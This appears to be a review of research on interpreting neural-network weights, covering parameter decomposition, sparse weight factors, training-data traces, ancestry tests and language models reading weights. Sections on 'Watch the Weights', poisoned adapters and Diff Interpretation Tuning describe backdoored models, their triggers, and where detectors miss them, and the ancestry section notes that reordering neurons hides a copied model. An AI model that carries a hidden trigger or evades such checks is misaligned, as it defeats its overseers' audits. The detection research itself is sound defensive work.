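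The second layer used only 15 query parts and 48 key parts. One query part was important at 97% of positions and one key part at 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction was strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones. Deleting this query part greatly reduced attention to recent positions, while deleting any other had little effect. In this model, one pair of parts produces attention to the previous token across several heads, although researchers usually attribute this behavior to a single head.

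Another query part responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", and a key part responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb back to "it", mostly in one head. The pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The model itself makes this mistake, so explaining it counts in favour of the decomposition.

The 15 query parts can account for at most 15 of the matrix's 768 dimensions. Unless the matrix has an unusually low rank, most of its directions must belong to parts that are almost never needed, or to Δ.

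### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts that this one prediction needs and found 150. Two routes through the network stand out:

- **From "princess".** Feed-forward parts in the first layer respond to the word, and attention in the last layer carries the information that it is female to the position of "lost". Deleting the attention-output part at the end of this route changes the model's top prediction to "his".
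- **From "lost".** Feed-forward parts in the third layer respond to the verb and make pronouns such as "her" more likely.

An easier version of the search only has to preserve the prediction when all the other parts are deleted together. It found six parts, which almost exactly match the two routes. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 90%, and they also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But at least some of the other parts must also matter to the prediction, because the most damaging combination of them lowers the probability of "her" to under 0.05%. Under the same kind of attack, the 150-part version still gives "her" a probability of 44%.

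The six parts leave out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions. This is a problem for other work too, because many published circuits come from searches that delete everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. Such a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still omit most of the computation behind it.

The version with "prince" and "his" also reduces to six parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence through only those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

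This comes closer to a mechanism than a list of top tokens does, because it follows information from input to output, but it is still incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the strength of each connection from gradients on one sentence, so they know how much one part influenced another on that sentence, but not the function that relates the two parts on other sentences.

They also edited the model by changing one part, which responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". They pointed the part's output direction at the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked without training, but a low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They chose this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so other edits will probably be harder.

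### Decomposing only what a task uses

The decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on, and required a second network much wider than the model. Decomposing the largest language models this way would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

In the ICML workshop paper *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. On those inputs, the parts must reproduce the model's output without Δ. On all other text, Δ stays fully switched on and can do whatever the parts don't. Training still requires this other text. When they trained on the chosen inputs alone, the parts were arbitrary in every direction those inputs didn't use, and deleting the parts disrupted the model on unrelated text.

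Extracting only the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6). It failed on everything else tested (a divergence of 2 or more), mostly predicting "the" for English text.

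They also decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". After they swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The method doesn't train for swaps, and they tried no other pairs, so this is good evidence that the parts carry those associations, although short memorised phrases are an easy case.

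The parts that the targeted method finds depend on the chosen inputs. For the two Python lines, it found 77 parts in the four-layer model, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. Parts that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. The method can also miss backup mechanisms, because the output doesn't change if Δ absorbs one of two parts that do the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS parts, and full decomposition has the same weakness. Someone trying to erase a fact from a model might therefore delete only one of its copies.

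### What if most parts are always in use?

Parameter decomposition can only separate mechanisms that the model uses at different times. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks don't use all their mechanisms on every input, but it isn't obvious that transformers are sparse in this way. The mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as general planning, might be active on most tokens.

The benefit of separating mechanisms depends on how often the model uses them. Suppose two mechanisms share a matrix, and the model uses each on a random 1% of tokens. Separate parts would require an average of 0.02 parts per token. Two parts that each mix both mechanisms would require about 0.04, twice as many, because a token that uses either mechanism needs both parts. If the model uses each mechanism on 99% of tokens, the figures are 1.98 and about 2.00, so there is almost no training pressure to separate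 them.

VPD can find parts that are nearly always active, as the previous-token pair shows, but telling apart several such parts in one matrix is harder. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a toy model that squeezes five features into two dimensions, multiplies the result by the identity matrix, and expands it again. Full decomposition finds one part per feature in the outer matrices, but only two permanently active parts in the identity matrix. Their directions are meaningless, since only their sum matters. The 120-degree matrix would give a similar result if later steps depended on the exact output, because deleting two of its parts changes 1.5 f₁ to f₁.

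The method also depends on data because the importances come from activations, so a part's role is established only for text like that used in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that their parts are at least pieces of the original weights, so any combination of them is a valid setting of the same model. A transcoder has a different architecture and can learn something the original never computes. In their tests, transcoders trained to preserve the final output became 3 to 20 times less accurate when they were inserted into the model in a different way, while VPD's accuracy stayed about the same.

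### Sparse factors of existing weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't train a second network at all. They approximate W by a product AB in which many of the entries of both matrices are zero. Each unit between A and B then reads from only some of the input's coordinates and writes to only some of the output's. For a fixed number of non-zero entries, they look for the A and B that minimise the error on a small sample of activations h:

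```
average of ‖hW − hAB‖²
```

For one matrix in GPT-2 small, this method needed a few thousand tokens, compared with about a million for the alternatives. It also worked on a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B, a model about 400 times as large as the one VPD decomposed. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45, but used 140 times as many tokens.

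At equal accuracy, the new units formed circuits with fewer connections than transcoders or a variant of VPD did. The comparison with VPD is not quite fair, because the original version never became accurate enough on a single matrix and Yan and colleagues had to change what it optimises. An exact SVD also needed more connections, partly because every singular pair of the GPT-2 matrix counts as connected to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs.

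The units seem to relate to the tasks. Yan and colleagues inspected six highly ranked units from a circuit for comparing numbers. On unrelated text, four of them responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements.

However, sparse factors don't solve superposition. A matrix is sparse only relative to a choice of axes, and the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. The 120-degree matrix is already as sparse as possible, with all zeros off the diagonal, so this method would return its two axes and miss the three features.

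Yan and colleagues also tested a version fitted only to W, without activations. With three quarters of the entries removed, it matched W more closely than the standard version did (37% error, compared with 42%), but it predicted text less well.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Developers can also make a model sparse from the start by forcing a growing share of its weights to zero during training. In some models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain non-zero. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, and the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, larger sparse models can have smaller circuits than small ones with the same performance, but it is still difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

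Such models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, according to an estimate that Yan and colleagues cite. A sparse model is a new model, so understanding it doesn't explain how an existing one works.

A small circuit in a sparse model may still leave out parts of the model that can do the same task. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, deleting the circuits found in a sparsely trained model hardly reduced its performance on two of four tasks, so the model didn't depend on the circuits for those two. However, only about 68% of that model's weights were zero, so the result may not apply to much sparser models.

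### Bilinear layers

A *bilinear* layer is a feed-forward layer that multiplies the gate and up results directly, without the non-linear function that makes such layers hard to read from their weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite work on such layers by Pearce and colleagues, who examined their weight matrices to extract circuits. The algebra is simple. If neuron n has gate weights g_n and up weights h_n, and adds an amount a_n along some output direction, then:

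```
output = sum over n of  a_n (g_n · x)(h_n · x)
       = xᵀ B x
       = sum over k of  λ_k (q_k · x)²
```

B is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights, and the q_k and λ_k are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. For a single neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂, this gives:

```
x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²
```

The output is positive when the two inputs have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. We can describe the neuron completely this way without running any text through it.

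However, the eigenvectors are perpendicular, so superposition causes the same problem as before. If a layer adds up the squares of three detectors 120 degrees apart, B is 1.5 times the identity matrix, and its eigenvectors again don't reveal the three detectors. Removing the non-linear function from an existing model would also change what it computes, so developers would have to train models with bilinear layers from the start.

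### The role of a single weight

In their July 2026 study of single weights, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked for descriptions that hold across all the text a model was trained for. They did this in four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 candidate rules, as short Python functions, for picking out such positions.
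3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies. This must undo at least 75% of the damage. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 25%.
4. Keep the best rule and test it on new text.

A rule may apply to at most half of all positions, since otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would pass. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero feed-forward weights that had a successful rule.

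| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The range of 12–31% in the paper's abstract doesn't match any of these columns, and the strictest test gives lower figures. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the figures by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. Single weights in dense models almost never pass, which is a good reason to look for parts that combine many weights.

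One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers and has only nine non-zero input weights. Some of them matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, a distinction that isn't visible in the neuron's overall activity. Another weight matters only at the words "import" and "from". The test identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes, so it doesn't show whether this weight makes the names of Python modules more likely there or some other continuation less likely.

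## What can weights reveal about a model's training data and history?

Parameter decomposition tries to explain how weights produce an output. Finding out where the weights came from can be easier, because training leaves traces in them whether or not anyone understands the computation. Telling how much of a finding came from the weights is often harder, because most of the methods below also need a base model, activations or a large collection of outside text.

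### Accuracy and training settings

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained 120,000 small image classifiers, about 30,000 on each of four datasets, to test whether weights alone reveal how accurate a network is. The networks all had the same structure, with 4,970 weights, but their training settings differed, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the amount of data.

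They described each layer's weights by seven numbers: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. They did the same for the layer's biases (constants that it adds to its output), which gave 56 numbers for a four-layer network. They then fitted decision trees to predict accuracy from these numbers, and tested them on networks not used for fitting:

```
R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the true accuracies)
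```

R² ranged from 0.984 to 0.993 across datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 0.984 for predictions from the 56 numbers, 0.970 from the full list of weights and 0.934 from the training settings alone.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because many of the networks had learned nothing. Suppose half of the networks have an accuracy of 10% and the other half vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Predicting the average accuracy of each network's half would then give an R² of 0.95. It can be easy to tell which networks learned nothing. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in all the near-chance networks and above 0.1 in all the others.

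Predictors fitted on one dataset also gave useful rankings of networks trained on another. Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.60–0.80, compared with 0.85–0.93 on the original dataset. For 216 much larger classifiers, it was only 0.28–0.59. At 0.28, 64% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the same year, Eilertsen and colleagues studied the related problem of predicting the training settings from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues didn't test language models, and training 120,000 large ones would cost too much. Atkinson tried tiny language networks with 5,000 parameters, each of which had learned to recognise either any string of a's or only those of even length. His predictor could tell the two kinds apart, but needed more than 100,000 example networks to do it well. For large language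 models, the closest equivalent is the tail exponent α, which needs no fitted predictor but doesn't rank models reliably.

### Tokens that training missed

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training, usually using a smaller collection of text than the training data. If a string is common in that collection but rare in the training data, it can become a token that the model is hardly ever trained on. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username in GPT-2's vocabulary. Tokens like this can make a model produce nonsense.

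They also leave traces in the weights. In the embedding matrix, a token's row gets a gradient only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, weight decay is the only thing that changes the row, assuming the developers apply it there:

```
length after n steps = starting length × (1 − ηλ)ⁿ
```

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the row shrinks to 5% of its starting length.

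In the unembedding matrix, every row changes at every step, because training raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others. With p_t for the probability the model gives token t, and h for the final hidden state, plain gradient descent gives:

```
change in row t =  η (1 − p_t) h    if t is the correct token
change in row t = −η p_t h          otherwise
```

Only the second rule applies to tokens that are never the correct next token, so their rows all move away from the typical hidden state and end up pointing in similar directions.

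Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used both effects to find under-trained tokens. They measured the length of each embedding row, and the angle between each unembedding row and the average row of some known unused tokens. They then prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

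OLMo's training data is public, so these measures can be compared with the number of times each token appeared in it. The measures tracked the counts over ten orders of magnitude. Prompting OLMo with the 2% of tokens whose weights looked most suspicious confirmed 175 as under-trained. Prompting it with all 49,575 testable tokens raised the total only to 191.

The number of confirmed tokens also indicates how much a model's training text differs from the text used to build its tokenizer. Pythia and OLMo share a tokenizer that was built from Pythia's training collection. The 6.7-billion-parameter Pythia model had 14 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which was trained on different text, had 178.

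*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) applied the idea to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. Their model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, reveals little about the training data except that it contains trillions of tokens and focuses on STEM subjects, coding and general knowledge. About 936 of the 201,088 tokens had very short embedding rows, with lengths of around 2. Most of these tokens were reserved placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, so their short rows reveal little about the data.

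The long rows were more surprising. The rows for common words such as "code" and "description" had lengths over 200, but so did the rows for some Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. Finke has no firm explanation, and one commenter objected that too many things affect a row's length for it to be conclusive.

Finke therefore asked GPT-OSS and GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows. A model isn't given the characters inside a token, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in its training data. All five models tested could translate some of the tokens at least half of the time, but none could translate others. This suggests that GPT-5 was trained on text containing phrases used on adult websites. The text may not have come from those websites, because some of the phrases also appear in lists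 of banned terms on GitHub. Finke used the weights only to choose which tokens to test, and the evidence came from the models' answers.

### Word lists from the output layer

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) looks for traces of training data by taking the SVD of the unembedding matrix, which requires only the weights and the tokenizer. Each output direction gives every token a score, and the paper lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. A list's coherence is the average cosine between its tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix.

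| Model | Two largest singular values | Tokens in the most coherent lists | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.8 and 11.4 | Punctuation and common English words | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.7 and 107.2 | Old English spellings with a long s, such as "itſelf" | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.4 and 22.9 | Korean characters | 0.62–0.66 |

Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a large amount of text printed before the nineteenth century and that the three spectra reflect different design philosophies. Miyashita doesn't check these inferences against any training data.

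Coherent lists are weak evidence of how common something was in training. The rows of tokens absent from the training data also point in similar directions, so Gemma's old spellings could form a tight group either because they were common in training or because they hardly appeared. Their presence in the vocabulary only suggests that the text used to build the tokenizer contained them. One could test the method on OLMo, whose true token counts are available.

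The lists also show only one end of each direction, and the singular vector's arbitrary sign determines which end. This matters most for the first direction. If all rows share a large component, nearly all tokens' scores on this direction will have the same sign, so the "top" 20 could be the tokens with the most of that component or the least. Old spellings also fill the list for Gemma's first direction.

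A component shared by every row can make the first singular value very large without affecting the model's predictions. In an ordinary output layer, adding the same vector c to every row adds c · h to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Differences in the first singular value are therefore poor evidence of different design philosophies. Subtracting the average row before taking the SVD would remove the shared component.

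Miyashita also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma's lists stayed the same, while several of Qwen's changed from brackets and punctuation to words in multiple languages. But Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are close together, between 22.9 and 14.3, so a fairly small update could have mixed their directions. Both before and after post-training, some of Qwen's lists contained words that Miyashita considered too inappropriate to publish. This suggests that post-training didn't remove the directions these words share, but it doesn't suggest that the model is likely to use the words.

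To find rarely trained tokens, the paper adds up each token's scores over all directions, ignoring their signs and weighting them by the singular values:

```
total(t) = sum over k of  σ_k |u_k(t)|
```

Here u_k(t) is token t's score in the k-th direction. The product σ_k u_k(t) is the component of the token's row along the k-th input direction, so this total is another measure of the row's length. For a row with components 3 and 4, the total is 7, while the usual length is 5. In GPT-OSS-120B, the tokens with low totals included Chinese lottery phrases, although Finke found similar phrases among the longest rows. The two results are compatible because Finke measured the embedding matrix and Miyashita measured the unembedding matrix. Someone who looked at only one matrix could easily misjudge how well the model had learned these tokens.

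### Finding text that matches a weight difference

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find actual text that could stand in for a model's fine-tuning data. Their method, SELECT, looks for text that would move the base model's weights in the direction of ΔW:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a large collection of outside text to label it.
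2. Compute how training on each text would change the last layer, both at the base model and at points on the straight line to the fine-tuned one.
3. Choose the text whose change best matches the direction to the fine-tuned model.
4. Add more texts one at a time, so that their combined change keeps matching that direction.

Simply ranking the texts works badly, because the best matches tend to be near-duplicates. Suppose ΔW points along (1, 1), and three texts would change the weights by (2, 0.1), (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). The first two have the largest dot products with ΔW, but their sum points 44 degrees away from it. The first and third together are only 6 degrees off. (The paper's formula is a plain sum of dot products, which would favour the first two, so the actual program presumably compares directions in some other way.)

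They tested SELECT by training new models on 1,000 selected texts. The first three rows below give GPT-2 medium's accuracy in classifying news articles, encyclopedia entries and film reviews. The last two give perplexity (lower is better) on web text.

| Test | Random texts | Texts with lowest perplexity | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 classes) | 65.6% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
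| DBPedia (14 classes) | 40.2% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (2 classes) | 55.2% | 54.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.15 | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

ΔW clearly helped in most of these tests. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, though, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well without using ΔW. The labels, which came from running the fine-tuned model, also provided information. Random Wikipedia passages with these labels gave 65.6% accuracy on AG News, where guessing would give 25%.

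The texts SELECT chose were substitutes for the training data and hardly resembled it. On a measure of the distance between two sets of texts, its choices for AG News were 1.07 from the real data, compared with 1.11 for random texts and 0.69 for a set made up entirely of real examples. For the Llama models, SELECT did about as well as random choice. Its choices got closer to the real data as the share of real training examples in the collection rose, so it might help someone locate a fine-tuning dataset that has already leaked.

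### Watching the directions that changed most

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for backdoors using the SVD of ΔW. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each attention-output and feed-forward output matrix, or 40 per layer. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of cosines between its activations and each direction. The method flags any later input that produces a cosine outside the range for that direction.

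If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for any given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the false-alarm rate should be no more than 0.26%.

| How the model was poisoned | Models | Triggered responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
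|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 5 | 100% in four models, 66.7% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45 | 93.3–100%, depending on the type of trigger | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

The paper gives a detection rate of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the adapter at 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this adapter's trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations, and they got much better results with different words. They also tested three models trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, and flagged 36% to 95% of responses to questions about that subject.

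The method gets its directions from the weights but needs activations to raise an alarm. It also needs the base model to compute ΔW. When the researchers took the SVD of the poisoned weights instead of ΔW, they flagged every triggered response in two of the five reinforcement-learning models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the last. False alarms rose to about 10%, which is higher than the last model's detection rate, so this version of the method was useless for that model.

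The method can catch a trigger when someone uses it. Like other activation studies, though, it will miss the backdoor in an audit beforehand unless the test conversations happen to contain the trigger.

The same directions also give some clues about ordinary fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. A language model then described the conversations with the highest and lowest values along each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore had the most emoji directions and used emoji most often, but Llama used them less often than OLMo despite having one more such direction.

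OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also check the directions against it. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up only about 0.1% of the data, but three directions matched them. Marketing made up 4–6% and matched two directions, while politics made up 2–4% and matched none. A matching direction is therefore some evidence that a topic was in the data, but the lack of one is little evidence that it wasn't. *Watch the Weights* suggests that some data hardly changes a model's behaviour, and so leaves no strong direction.

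### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe its own weight difference, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made 4,760 fine-tunes of a single model. Each fine-tune brought up a different topic, such as basketball, only when the message began with a code containing a particular three-digit prefix, which served as the trigger.

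They then trained one additional adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes. When added to any of them, it should make the model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly:

```
minimise over A:  average over i of  loss(answer_i | question, base + ΔW_i + A)
```

The adapter A is the same for every fine-tune, so it can't simply store one answer. A language model rated the answers for the remaining 100 fine-tunes from 1 to 5. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on average. Asking the fine-tunes directly, without the adapter or the trigger, scored 1.21. Having another model guess the topic from 20 ordinary questions and answers scored 1.38. The method scored 4.66 and 4.58 with kinds of trigger that were absent from the adapter's training.

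A second adapter learned to give the headline summarising the news stories used in a fine-tune, and scored 4.22. Neither adapter could perform the other's task.

| Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

So far, the method requires thousands of labelled fine-tunes of the same base model and some idea of what to look for. It also failed to recover the triggers. For each of five models, an adapter trained to name the prefix got it right in none of 100 cases, no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues suggest that an input is harder to identify than a behaviour, because the adapter may be able to identify a behaviour just by setting off some version of it and naming it.

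This explanation raises doubts about whether the adapter reads weights at all. It never receives ΔW as data, and may instead be responding to the activations the model produces when it runs with ΔW in place. Goel and colleagues leave this open. By contrast, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gives Claude, Anthropic's language model, the weights of a small network as arrays of numbers and asks what kind of text the network was trained on. Claude is not allowed to run the network.

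### Poisoned adapters

Public repositories host large numbers of adapters, and nobody can test them for backdoors using triggers they don't know. Some detectors therefore examine only the weights. They may pass the raw weights to a classifier, or first compute statistics such as how concentrated the singular values are. *PEFTGuard* (2024), which uses a classifier, reported accuracy close to 100% in most of its tests.

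Detectors based on weight statistics do worse on attacks unlike those they were built to catch. The rank, learning rate and length of training all affect an adapter's spectrum, so a detector can learn to recognise the training settings shared by a set of poisoned adapters instead of the poisoning itself. Atkinson saw a similar drop without any attacks. His network put the right object among its top ten guesses for 86% of ordinary classifiers, but for classifiers trained to pick out two kinds of object, it put both in the top ten only 8% of the time.

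When poisoned adapters are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly clean ones. If 10 of 10,000 adapters are poisoned, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate will flag about 200 clean adapters and at most 10 poisoned ones. The detector could still help choose which adapters to examine more closely.

### Was one model built from another?

If a developer continues training someone else's model, the new weights start as a copy of the old ones. Two models can also be similar because they learned from similar text, so a test of ancestry has to rule out that explanation.

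Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues do this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) by using the fact that the order of neurons is arbitrary. Two independently trained models might learn the same things, but there is no reason for matching neurons to be in the same positions. In its simplest form, the test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the corresponding matrices of models A and B are.
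2. Shuffle A's neurons at random, moving their weights with them, and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled version is at least as similar to B as the original is.

```
p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffles)
```

If none of 99 shuffles produces a similarity as high as the original, p is 0.01. When the models have independent random starting weights, a p-value this low occurs at most 1% of the time, whatever data they learned from. The tests correctly identified all the related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 published models. They don't need training data, but they need both models' weights and make assumptions about how the models were trained. Someone could hide a copy by reordering its neurons, so another test first matches neurons by their activations. It is harder to evade but doesn't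 give exact p-values.

A public dispute in July 2025 involved a much cruder comparison. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group computed the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it varied across the layers of the two models. The correlation was 0.927, which the group took as evidence that Huawei had continued training Qwen instead of training a model from scratch.

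Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that Pangu was not built by further training another company's model and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used. Critics of the comparison objected that unrelated models can have high correlations.

The critics' objection is sound, because any two quantities that rise with depth will be correlated. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 5 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.96. A correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how often independently trained models of similar design reach it. Outsiders also cannot verify Huawei's denial from a correlation. A shuffling test would be much more informative, because it would compare the positions of individual weights instead of one summary number per layer.

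## Can a language model read another network's weights?

Researchers designed each method for tracing a model's history to answer one kind of question. A language model that could read weights the way it reads text would be more flexible, because anyone could ask it anything about any network. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can already do some of this. They use *weight-space programming* to mean a language model reading, editing or writing another network's weights by reasoning about them, without gradient descent. They predict that language models will soon use it to do the work of optimizers such as Adam.

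Astra had very different kinds of help in the eight experiments. In the table, a forward pass means running the network on one batch of inputs, and PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 23,824 | Weights as text | 3 of 3 |
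| Repair a driving controller that gets stuck | 171,664 | Weights as text, one recorded failure | Success rate rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play three simple games | About 20,000 | Game rules and source code | Beat PPO networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Find the copying heads in three character models | 7.2 million each | Python | Exact in all three |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two Gemma 3 models | 270 million each | Python | 0 of 4 |
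| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million each | Python, a few runs of the models | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 forward passes | Beat a PPO network of the same size |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | 800 million | Python, up to 50 forward passes | MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The summary of the work describes what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights" and then introduces the Qwen result with "Likewise". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, calls this misleading. Astra worked from raw numbers without tools only in the first three rows, on networks of at most 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs. Honnibal argues that a single technique that worked in both settings would be a deep ability, but that these are separate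 techniques.

### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

The game networks take the state of a simplified game on a 10 by 10 grid and choose a move. The prompt labels five input channels: the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. With 100 squares per channel, there are 500 inputs, each with 32 weights leading to the first hidden layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to a labelled square.

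Computing the magnitude of each list of 32 numbers is enough to show which squares matter. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, did this in three lines of Python and plotted the results. In the Breakout network, the large weights for the agent form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, the maze is visible. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from these pictures, and that only the mental arithmetic is superhuman.

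Astra seems unusually good at turning lists of numbers into pictures. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it the raw colour values of a playing card as one long list, without the image's dimensions, and it correctly guessed the jack of spades. But weaker models can also read the game networks. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave Qwen the original prompts, and it answered correctly for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, each after about an hour.

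The answers do depend on the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) cites a replication by the Alan Turing Institute in which accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within their matrices. Much of the rest of the reader's success came from the labelled grid, because it showed what each position meant.

### Recognition and memory

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Subham Kundu repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using new networks for the first seven. Kundu set the grading rules in advance and ran most tests three to five times per network. Kundu also included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised them all as such.

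The new game networks play Atari games by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude named Pong and Freeway in all five attempts, Breakout in four and Ms. Pac-Man in none. For Pong and Breakout, it found the few bytes with unusually large weights, which almost exactly matched the ones Kundu had measured. It then compared these bytes with memory maps it recalled. In the Breakout map, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Claude also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no map that fitted them.

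In another test, Kundu added unused inputs and actions to four control networks to give them all the same shape. The shape happened to match that of LunarLander, a well-known landing task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When a second shape matched a different benchmark, Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed the unused inputs and answered correctly. The weights of an unused input get no gradient, so they keep their random starting values. In one attempt, Claude used this to infer from the weights that six inputs were in use, and correctly concluded that the task was Acrobot. Usually, though, it relied on the shape alone.

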